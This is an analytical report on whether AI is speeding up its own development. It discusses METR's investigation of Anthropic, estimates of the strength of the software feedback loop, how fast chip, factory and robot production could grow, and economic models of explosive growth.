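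In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This measures growth in OpenAI's use of AI, not in its research output. In September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that could, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) noted that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed a person to step in. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

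Controlled trials give much smaller effects than the polls. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced open-source programmers were doing anyway. In early 2025, the programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero.

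METR thinks AI was probably speeding up these programmers by late 2025. It also thinks the true effect could be much larger than the trial shows, because some of the programmers and tasks that benefited most may have dropped out of the experiment. The trials therefore don't refute the fourfold figure for Anthropic in 2026, which also concerns newer models and different work, but they show that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

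Even a true fourfold gain in employee productivity would not make AI progress four times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that AI progress would go 1.75 times as fast if AI were as useful as having all employees work at four times their normal speed. It says Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be that useful already.

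### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the investigation lasted from 12 August to 29 October and covered training, computing power and test results for unreleased models. The investigators also interviewed about 15 key staff and published their report on 5 November.

The scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

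Including unreleased models noticeably changes this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, whose training finished between July and October. thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one can argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's published estimates were also lower. It estimated at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

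METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computing power. If so, the pace of progress from other sources must have more than doubled. On the earlier estimates, growing training runs add 9 or 10 index points a year and better algorithms add about 7. For the total to nearly double while the contribution from training runs stayed the same, the contribution from algorithms would have to roughly triple. This calculation is rough because Anthropic's training runs may not have grown at the industry's usual rate.

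AI's share of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. That is almost exactly what Redwood Research expected if staff really worked four times as fast. Either Anthropic's employees really are several times as productive as they were, or extra labour speeds up AI research more than Redwood assumed, or METR's 80% is too high.

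In informal Slack polls, employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Interviewees said that AI mostly works as an assistant, and that its fully autonomous contributions are still small but may soon matter more.

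The index may also exaggerate the improvement in other kinds of work, because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The findings apply to one company, which exercised its right to remove confidential information and cut most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

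Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much.

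METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they interpreted the data to fit their views. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that nobody else outside Anthropic can check. The measured acceleration of Anthropic's scores is fairly well supported, but the evidence that AI caused 80% of it is much weaker.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

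A company can get twice as fast with AI's help and still depend on growing numbers of people and chips. Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if those inputs stopped growing.

The strength of the software loop, or core loop, is the product of two elasticities. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up the discovery of new improvements by 1.1%, the loop's strength is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88.

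Past progress also affects research directly, by making further improvements harder or easier to find. This second elasticity is 1 − β in the idea equation. Acceleration sustains itself if

direct effect of past progress + strength of the core loop > 1

If β is 1, the direct effect is 0, and a core loop of 0.88 is too weak on its own to make progress accelerate. Lowering β to 0.8 raises the direct effect to 0.2, so the two add up to 1.08 and progress accelerates.

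Nobody has measured these elasticities separately, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into quantities with at least some data:

r × gain in research effort per index point × index points per gain in efficiency > 1

They take r to be 1, because efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, which corresponds to 4.5 points per doubling, so the middle term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. This means each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

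They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, based on a fourfold gain spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the higher-scoring Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. The strength of the loop would then be about 0.56. If staff and computing power stopped growing, and λ and β were both 1, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the last.

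This is compatible with METR's result, because a feedback loop below the threshold still amplifies what people put in. In the earlier example, a k of 0.5 doubled the laboratory's gain. With a loop strength of 0.56, steady growth in research staff and computing power would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop.

### What could make the estimate wrong

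The 9% per point comes from a poll in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. If AI only doubled staff productivity, the figure would be a little over 4% per point. The poll also asked about Mythos Preview, but the 16-point lead belongs to Opus 4.8. Total research effort also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because labour is only one of the inputs.

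The 9% figure could also be too low, because it is an average since early 2025 and the return on each point has probably risen since then. The employees' answers rose from 4 times in March 2026 to about 12 times in October. At METR's doubled pace, Anthropic's models might have gained around 15 points in those seven months, which would give 7 or 8% per point. That doesn't suggest a rising return, but it relies on two polls, which are weak evidence.

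The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved. Research effort triples each year throughout the table, and only the growth rate of efficiency varies.

| Efficiency gain per year | r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest published estimate of efficiency growth, 9% per point would already be enough. But the companies have recently put far more computing power into AI researchers. If this has made research effort grow faster than threefold, r is lower and the threshold is higher. Dividing one growth rate by the other also assumes that progress has settled at a steady rate, and the same assumption probably made the simple estimate for chess too high.

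A loop above the threshold might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work that suit it and is then limited by the rest. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, AI can make it at most twice as fast.

One experiment used NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of additional speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results look very different from Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up, perhaps because people had already found the easy improvements to NanoGPT. The curve showing the agents' progress comes from a single run.

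Some algorithmic improvements also seem to work well only in large training runs, so software progress on a fixed number of chips might be slower than it has been in the past. But researchers may have found those methods because their computing power kept growing, and with a fixed supply they might have looked for different ones.

The calibration also leaves out revenue. Better AI brings in money for more chips and data, which could push the total above 1 when the core loop alone is below 1.

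Ord warns that a measured loop strength above 1 is only some evidence of an explosion, and one below 1 is only some evidence against it, because the strength can change later. He suggests that companies also report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

### Naam's objection and the replies

The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker than Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that it would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden explosion soon.

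His estimate implies a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.56. Much of the disagreement could depend on whether one believes the polls. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 if AI made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times. Given METR's trials, that isn't an unreasonable guess.

According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on the economics blog Noahpinion, Naam also argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that each further gain in capability should speed up research by less, and that continued acceleration would take exponentially more money and computing power. Naam saw no sign that progress had accelerated. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it costs more than the last,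 and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Naam examines the time horizon in a follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real research is messier. He uses OpenAI's internal data on the length of real tasks that its systems complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the scenario *AI 2027* would predict. He says METR understands the problem and is working on better tests.

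METR's report is the strongest reply to Naam's claim that nothing has accelerated, because it includes models he could not have known about in September. It is a weaker answer to his point about benchmarks, because Anthropic's index also favours tasks that are easy to check. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has published less detailed data than OpenAI. The two sides are therefore mostly looking at different companies and different kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues allow that both could be right, as AI might speed up algorithm design and coding a great deal while its broader abilities improve more slowly.

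The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI will improve at AI research as it has at mathematics. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account it has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks that in AI research, as in mathematics, enormous persistence will turn up many easy discoveries. But unlike proofs, many ideas in AI research have to be tested with experiments on scarce chips.

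Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report, including Christiano and the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with moving toward shorter timelines but thinks some of the forecasters are overreacting. He asks why their forecasts should be so sensitive to the exact points on one company's graph, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

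## How fast chips, factories and robots could multiply

The software loop runs on the chips a company already has. Getting more or better chips means designing and printing them, building new factories, and eventually building mines, power stations and robots. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares how long one round of each loop takes today. A software improvement takes about three months to feed back into research, because developers have to train a new model. A better chip takes many months, because factories have to adopt the new technology and print enough chips to make a difference. New chip factories take years to build.

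AI will probably also take over the physical loops later than software research. AI companies can record how their own staff do software research and train AI on the records. Chip researchers work for other companies, often learn their trade from experienced colleagues, and have to test ideas in physical experiments. Building and running chip factories involves the widest range of tasks, many of which need better robots than anyone has today.

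Even a slow feedback loop can make progress accelerate. Forethought gives very rough odds that each loop, once automated, would do this on its own: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The odds for all three together are 90%. These estimates leave out obstacles such as regulation and conflict. Chip production has the highest odds of the three because twice as many robots and factories can build twice as much, even without new ideas. Any improvement in the robots then makes the next doubling faster.

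### Better chips

To improve an AI chip, engineers first design a new version and test it in simulations, which usually takes two years or more. A factory makes some samples, and the engineers correct any faults. The factory then prints the chips on silicon wafers, each of which goes through around a thousand steps over about three months. Workers package the chips, build them into servers and install the servers in a data centre, where better AI systems can start on the next design.

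AI could help most with chip design and testing, which engineers already do largely on computers. Without new manufacturing methods, it could do much less to shorten the three months of printing, because each wafer has to go through most of the steps one after another.

The delay also depends on the kind of improvement. Factories can often start printing a new design from a company like Nvidia straight away. But when the Dutch company ASML improves the machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers, it has to build new ones and its customers have to install them. New materials from basic science can take far longer.

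Forethought estimates that each doubling of hardware research inputs has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. This is an r of 5, or a β of 0.2 if λ is 1, the same as in the chip-density data. If the amount of AI labour doubled each time computing power per dollar did, every doubling would take 57% as long as the one before. If the first took two years, the next three would take 14 months, 8 months and 4.5 months. Printing one batch of wafers takes almost 4.5 months, so the acceleration would stop after about four years unless manufacturing also got faster.

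Even that series is optimistic. New chips make up only part of the stock at first, so AI labour would grow more slowly than chip quality. The five doublings also reflect growth in laboratories and equipment, which AI researchers would not replace. Forethought expects the return on thinking alone to be lower than five doublings, but still above one.

### More chip factories

A new chip factory needs a site, permits, a building with extremely clean air, and hundreds of specialised machines. Engineers then adjust the machines until most of the chips work. John VerWey of Georgetown University found that factories built between 1990 and 2020 in the United States took about 24 months from the start of construction to production, and those in Japan took about 19 months.

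Chipmaking machines are another source of delay. Each of ASML's most advanced machines has more than 100,000 parts, many of them from specialised suppliers. Doubling the world's chip factories would require ASML to make many more machines, and its suppliers would have to expand first.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, thinks AI could speed this up a lot. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he says chip companies expand far more slowly than they could because a factory is a very risky investment. If demand falls, the company has spent billions on a plant it doesn't need. In 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, got 6% of its revenue from AI chips and expected the share to reach the teens within five years. Shulman expected faster growth, and TSMC later reported a share in the mid-teens for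 2024.

A shortage of trained staff also slows expansion. Shulman suggests that AI systems with expert knowledge could direct less skilled workers, and that better planning could keep every stage of production running day and night.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that AI systems would have the necessary knowledge. In a debate with METR's Ajeya Cotra, published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Cotra replies that companies will have good reason to train AI in these skills, and that capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Unlike the people in Lee's thought experiment, AI systems could also learn from staff who are still at work. But much of that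 learning would have to happen inside factories, no faster than the machines run.

### From human workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, extends the argument to all physical production. In the first stage it describes, AI directs human workers. Some AI systems watch the work through phones or other sensors and give advice as it happens, while others plan whole factories and supply chains. This stage comes first because it needs no new robots.

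Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could grow about tenfold this way. The best manual workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. They also expect the manual workforce to double as office workers change jobs. That doubling seems optimistic for the world as a whole, where manual workers already greatly outnumber office workers. The tenfold gain could happen only once. If it took ten years, output would double about every three years during that time, and further growth would need another source.

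In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. The robots and factories together must be able to make more of every kind of machine and material they use, but no single robot has to be able to copy itself. One factory might make motors, another the machines that make motors, and a third the steel for both. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, because people built today's equipment for human bodies.

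The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at close to the scale of atoms. Small things are usually quicker to build. In Forethought's 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times of about a week. No such machines exist, so there is much less evidence for their speed than for the speed of ordinary factories.

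### How long a machine takes to pay for itself

Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and produces output worth $100,000 a year after paying for materials and energy. If its owner spends all of this on more machines, there will be two machines after one year, four after two and eight after three. In general,

doubling time ≈ cost of the machine / value of its yearly output

Davidson and Hadshar apply this to American manufacturing, which used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a doubling time of about two years. Human labour accounts for roughly half the costs, but they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of replacing workers. Better management by AI could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

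A system that had to copy power stations, mines and railways as well as factories would grow more slowly than manufacturing alone, because they need more equipment for each dollar of output. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses standard data on American industry and still finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. In an interview with Fin Moorhouse (2026) for Forethought's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder says he bases this result on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and assumes that labour is free. The result therefore includes suppliers, and he thinks it holds even with heavy regulation. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Binder has shown that such growth is possible but not how likely it is.

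Davidson and Hadshar's second estimate compares the price of a robot with the value of its work. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock could do three times as many hours, and if it were also twice as productive as the average worker, it would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, roughly what humanoid robots cost now, it would pay for itself in five months.

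They consider a doubling time of five months too short. A robot's price today includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double in a year, that part of the price would be ten times as high. Building factories in weeks instead of years would also be very expensive, if it is possible at all.

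Both problems mostly disappear if the doubling time is two years. A robot would then do $480,000 worth of work per doubling. Even if the whole $100,000 price were factory costs, those costs would rise only fivefold, to $500,000. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the estimate to about a year, because cheap AI could replace the engineers and managers who may account for half of a robot's cost.

The research note puts less weight on this method, and the wage is probably its weakest part. A robot can do $240,000 worth of work a year only while human labour stays scarce, and hundreds of millions of robots would push the price of that labour down. The note also gives somewhat different estimates of the first doubling time, "on the order of a year" in one place and a few years in another.

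### What construction time does to the doubling time

A delay between paying for a factory and using it slows growth, and simple algebra shows by how much. If machines pay for themselves in P years and new ones take L years to build, the stock settles at a continuous growth rate g, where

g = e^(−gL) / P

and the doubling time is ln 2 / g. The exponential term is there because the machines that start work today were paid for by the smaller stock that existed L years ago. The table ignores wear and tear.

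| Time for a machine to pay for itself | No delay | One year to build | Two years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17 months | 24 months | 29 months |
| 1 year | 8 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 1 month | 3 weeks | 4.5 months | 7 months |

(With no delay, a payback time of one year gives eight months because each new machine starts contributing immediately instead of at the end of the year.)

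Doubling can take less than two years even if each factory takes two years to build, because builders can start new factories before they finish the earlier ones. But the construction time cancels most of the benefit of a very short payback time.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman says that Nvidia's H100 chip costs about $30,000 and has computing power close to that of a human brain. He argues that if better software let one chip do the work of a skilled person who earns $100 an hour, the chip would pay for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous use.

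He accepts that fast expansion would cost more. TSMC had about $70 billion in revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion worth of plants and equipment. To pay for all those plants and equipment out of one year's revenue, on top of its normal costs, it would have to charge almost two and a half times as much. Even if the price of the whole chip rose that much, the chip would pay for itself in a month. But if a factory takes two years to build, the table gives a doubling time of seven months.

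### How the doubling time would fall

If robots become half as expensive to make, the same spending buys twice as many, so the stock should grow twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar ask how many times production has to double before costs halve. They found no trustworthy data for robots, but studies of other industries give about 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals and 2 to 10 for energy. The figure for the whole economy is about 3. They expect the robot stock's growth rate to double after the stock itself has doubled 1 to 5 times.

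Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and each later one gets shorter at a steady rate. How soon the doubling time falls to about six weeks depends heavily on that rate.

| Doublings of the stock that halve the cost | Time until it doubles every six weeks | Size of the stock by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 2 years | 8 times |
| 3 | about 4 years | 512 times |
| 5 | about 7 years | about 33,000 times |

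These figures assume that construction time shrinks along with costs. If factories still took two years to build, cutting the payback time from a year to a month would shorten the doubling time only from 20 months to 7. AI would therefore have to find ways to build faster as well as more cheaply. Shulman thinks companies would choose such methods even if the factories wore out sooner, since a factory that pays for itself within months doesn't need to last for decades.

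The three loops could combine in different ways. In Forethought's gradual scenario, the software and chip-design loops are too weak to accelerate progress on their own, so AI improves at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace until robots build enough chip factories to speed it up. In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold, then slows until industry catches up. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting technology shortens the physical delays before progress can slow.

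### Living things that double in days

Shulman cites biology as evidence that much faster physical growth is possible. Some cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, double in as little as 12 hours, and duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles in a couple of days. Fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks, and each new fly has a brain, muscles and sense organs. Davidson and Hadshar add that rat populations can double in about six weeks in good conditions.

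Wiblin, Shulman's interviewer, objects that larger and more complicated organisms generally reproduce more slowly. Human population grows by at most about 4% a year, so it takes nearly 18 years to double. An industrial economy is much more complicated than a fruit fly, so it might also take years to double.

Shulman agrees that the pattern is real but attributes much of it to scarce food and long childhoods. Chickens bred by farmers grow larger in six weeks than a wild adult because they have as much food as they can eat. People also need many years to learn adult skills, while a company can copy a trained AI system onto every new computer.

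Biology shows that the laws of physics allow complicated objects to copy themselves in days, but not whether engineers or AI can find a way to do this with steel and silicon, or how long that would take. A duckweed plant also makes all of its own parts from water, air, light and a few minerals, while robots need parts from thousands of factories. For the whole system to double, the supply of every essential part has to double.

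### Materials, permits and repairs

Shulman expects the supply of minerals to keep up, because better technology and more energy let miners use poorer ores. That has worked so far, but at growth rates of a few percent a year. According to the International Energy Agency, new mines have taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. If mines take longer to open than factories, ore supply could limit growth for a while, even with plenty of ore in the ground.

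The best solar panels take less than a year to produce the energy that went into making them, and some types take only about eight months in sunny deserts. Shulman notes that the price of solar panels has fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1, and thinks another tenfold improvement could let solar energy double in about a month. But savings on labour and many other costs contributed to the fall in price, so the energy needed to make a panel may be much harder to cut.

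Permits can delay a project for years, and many rich countries restrict new factories, power plants and houses. Shulman argues that some governments would welcome the robots, as the United Arab Emirates welcomed builders in Dubai, and that other countries would follow to avoid falling behind economically and militarily. He thinks restrictions on nuclear power are a poor comparison because a country that imposes them gives up only somewhat cheaper and cleaner electricity. But a single welcoming country would still depend on mines and machine makers elsewhere. Shulman also accepts that the great powers might agree to slow down.

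He also considers steps that take a fixed time, such as growing a crystal or waiting for metal to cool. He hasn't found one that would stop fast growth, since companies can run many such processes at once or look for alternatives. Running them in parallel increases the output of each round but doesn't shorten the round.

Lee worries most about robot hands and repairs. Robots still handle objects much less well than people, and a robot that needs a new motor every week is of little use. Repairs also affect criticality. If a robot takes a year to produce enough to cover its own cost but wears out after six months, it produces only half a replacement, so k is 0.5 and the population dies out. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by poor control software than by poor bodies, and that AI is more likely to fix the software quickly.

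Lee also expects people to remain necessary for small parts of many jobs. A robot might do 99% of the work in a mine, for example, but a person would have to do the rest. If people had to do 1% of all work, the same number of workers could support at most a hundred times as much production. Production could then double six or seven times before this limit stopped the loop.

### How fast industries have really grown

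History offers several cases of very fast physical growth.

| What grew | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft built per year, United States | 1939 to 1943 | about 1 year |
| Total output, United States | 1940 to 1943 | about 4 years |
| Solar power capacity, world | 2010 to 2023 | about 2.5 years |
| AI chips made per year | recent | about 1 year |
| Robots in use, world | most recent doubling | 6 years |

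American factories increased aircraft production from about 5,900 in 1939 to 86,000 in 1943, partly by converting car plants and hiring people who were unemployed or in other jobs. Even so, Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan, which it began building in 1941, didn't reach its full rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944. Total American output grew much more slowly than aircraft production because the economy as a whole couldn't draw workers and materials from elsewhere. It also spent much of its output on weapons, which can't build more factories. A robot economy that reinvested nearly all its output might therefore grow faster.

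80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that car factories could be converted to make robots. These factories make about 90 million cars a year, and the article estimates that they could instead make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots. The number of robots could therefore grow very quickly at first, without many new factories. After that, growth would depend on how fast the factories and their suppliers could multiply.

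Cheaper machines speed up growth only if nothing else limits it. For example, the cost of electricity from large new solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, but solar power's percentage growth slowed. World capacity rose from about 40 gigawatts to about 1,400 over that period. It grew by about 80% in 2011, but the last doubling before 2023 took around three years. Solar companies had to find customers and connections to the electricity grid, and they didn't reinvest all their output in making more panels.

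Data centres show how fast companies can build when they expect very high returns. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days, then doubled the number of chips in another 92. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled about every year since 2019.

But most of these data centres use chips from factories that already existed, and AI has taken up a growing share of those factories' output. TSMC's total revenue rose by about 30% in 2024, a rate that would double it in 2.6 years. Shulman says other makers of complex products have grown by 30% to 50% a year for many years, which means doubling every 1.7 to 2.6 years.

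A single industry can therefore double in about a year when it can draw on the rest of the economy. None of these cases shows a whole industrial system copying itself that fast, but they also lacked a workforce that grew with output. Two to four years is a more defensible estimate than one year for the whole system's first doubling.

The number of robots has grown more slowly so far, but even Lee's sceptical forecast implies much faster growth. He expects at least 100 million practical robots to exist within 10 to 20 years of a good working prototype. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Reaching 100 million from there takes about ten doublings, or one every one to two years. Lee disagrees with the optimists mainly about when a robot worth copying will exist. Cotra thinks that within ten years, AI and robots will more likely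 than not be able to sustain and expand themselves without people, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

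## How much faster the world economy could grow

The world economy can't grow much by adding machines alone, because people still have to work with them. If capital earns a third of all income, doubling the world's machines and buildings without adding workers would raise output by only about 26%. If AI systems and robots could do nearly every job, investors could pay for more workers as well as more machines, and growth would no longer depend on how fast the human population grows.

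In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) calls an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people can invest part of what they produce in more machines. Workers were accumulable too, as long as better harvests led to larger families, but that ended with the demographic transition. AI that could do any job would make labour accumulable again. Doubling both the machines and the AI workers would roughly double output even without new technology, and the higher output could help pay for the next doubling.

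In many of the models Davidson reviews, AI could speed up growth without being a perfect substitute for people. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour only has to rise above 1. Output can then keep growing with a fixed number of workers, as long as the stock of machines grows. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed number of workers caps output, however many machines are added. Estimates for the United States run from 0.45 to 0.87, so AI would have to raise the elasticity, not just add machines.

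### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson's growth modes extrapolate from history, but he has also made a forecast from standard growth theory. In Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the production equation, with his numbers filled in, is

output = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

where A is technology, L is labour, M is computers and K is all other capital, including education. Each exponent is an elasticity, so 1% more labour raises output by 0.25%. The exponents add up to 0.77, which means that doubling every input raises output by only 71%. Hanson chose these diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative.

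He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% and the price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. Growth is then

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

and output doubles every 16 years. The top line adds up the effects of better technology, more people and cheaper computers. Dividing by 0.48 accounts for reinvestment, since higher output pays for more capital and computers, which raise output again.

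Once machines can do human jobs at a competitive price, labour's exponent of 0.25 moves over to computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The numerator is now five times as large, because cheap computers matter for much more of production, and the denominator is about half as large, because reinvestment also buys labour. Output grows at a continuous rate of 45% a year, which makes the economy 57% larger after one year and doubles it every 18 months. If customers insist on people for some services, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

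Nearly all of this speed-up comes from the falling price of computers. If the price halved every four years instead of every two, output would take 2.8 years to double. If it stopped falling, growth would be 1% / 0.23, or 4.3%, the same as before machines took over. Hanson also assumes that new machines start work the moment someone pays for them and never wear out. Construction delays alone would considerably slow a loop this fast.

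In a variation of the model, technology improves with production experience instead of at a fixed rate. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the economy has no steady growth rate. A model this sensitive is nearly useless for forecasting, and Hanson bases his conclusions on the conservative version.

Wages in his model fall as fast as computer prices, since nobody pays a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. People could still get much richer on average if they kept a constant share of the world's capital, but those who lived only on their wages would not.

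### Growth with and without new technology

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, don't assume that returns diminish as strongly as Hanson does. One of their models includes research, and data from Bloom and colleagues imply research returns r of about 0.32 for the American economy. At that value, technology doubles about once for every three doublings of research effort. The software loop needs an r above 1 to accelerate, but a whole economy can accelerate with a much lower r, because its output also pays for more workers and machines directly.

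Let d be the number of times output doubles when all workers and machines double once and technology stays the same. Growth accelerates if

r + d > 1

If a second identical factory produces as much as the first, d is 1. Doubling the AI workers, the machines and the research effort then doubles output directly and eventually improves technology by 25% (2^0.32), so output rises 2.5-fold. Because output has grown faster than the inputs, the next doubling of inputs takes about a fifth less time if the economy keeps saving the same share of its output.

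With r at 0.32, growth accelerates as long as d is above 0.68. The most likely reason for a lower d is that some inputs, such as land and energy, can't be copied the way factories can. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, partly because built-up land covers only about 1.5% of Earth's habitable land. They admit that new limits, such as population growth, have appeared before, and a crude extrapolation from history gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold.

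Their other model assumes no technological progress. Investors put a fixed share of output, the saving rate, into AI workers and ordinary capital. Halving the saving rate halves the growth rate, while a tenfold fall in the price of an AI worker makes growth five times as fast. The table assumes a saving rate of 20%.

| Price of an AI worker | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
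| $150,000 | 6% | 12 years |
| $15,000 | 30% | 2.3 years |
| $1,500 | 150% | 5.5 months |

The middle row is their estimate for 2023, based on a rough guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second and on the price of the chips needed to match that. If the brain does ten times as many, the top row applies and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, so an AI worker could become ten times cheaper in a little over eight years.

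The model leaves out robots. If every AI worker also needed a $100,000 robot, growth would be about 7% and output would take ten years to double, although a robot that works day and night replaces more than one person. Chips also wear out or become obsolete. If a third of them did so every year, 30% growth would require a saving rate of about 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. Erdil and Besiroglu don't strongly endorse the figures, but in the model, cheap enough substitutes for workers are sufficient for explosive growth, even if technological progress doesn't speed up.

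### Research sectors that speed each other up

AI could also help chip research, software research and ordinary production at the same time. Better technology in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated the strength of the software loop, left measuring the condition for acceleration with this economic feedback to future work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) provides a model for it.

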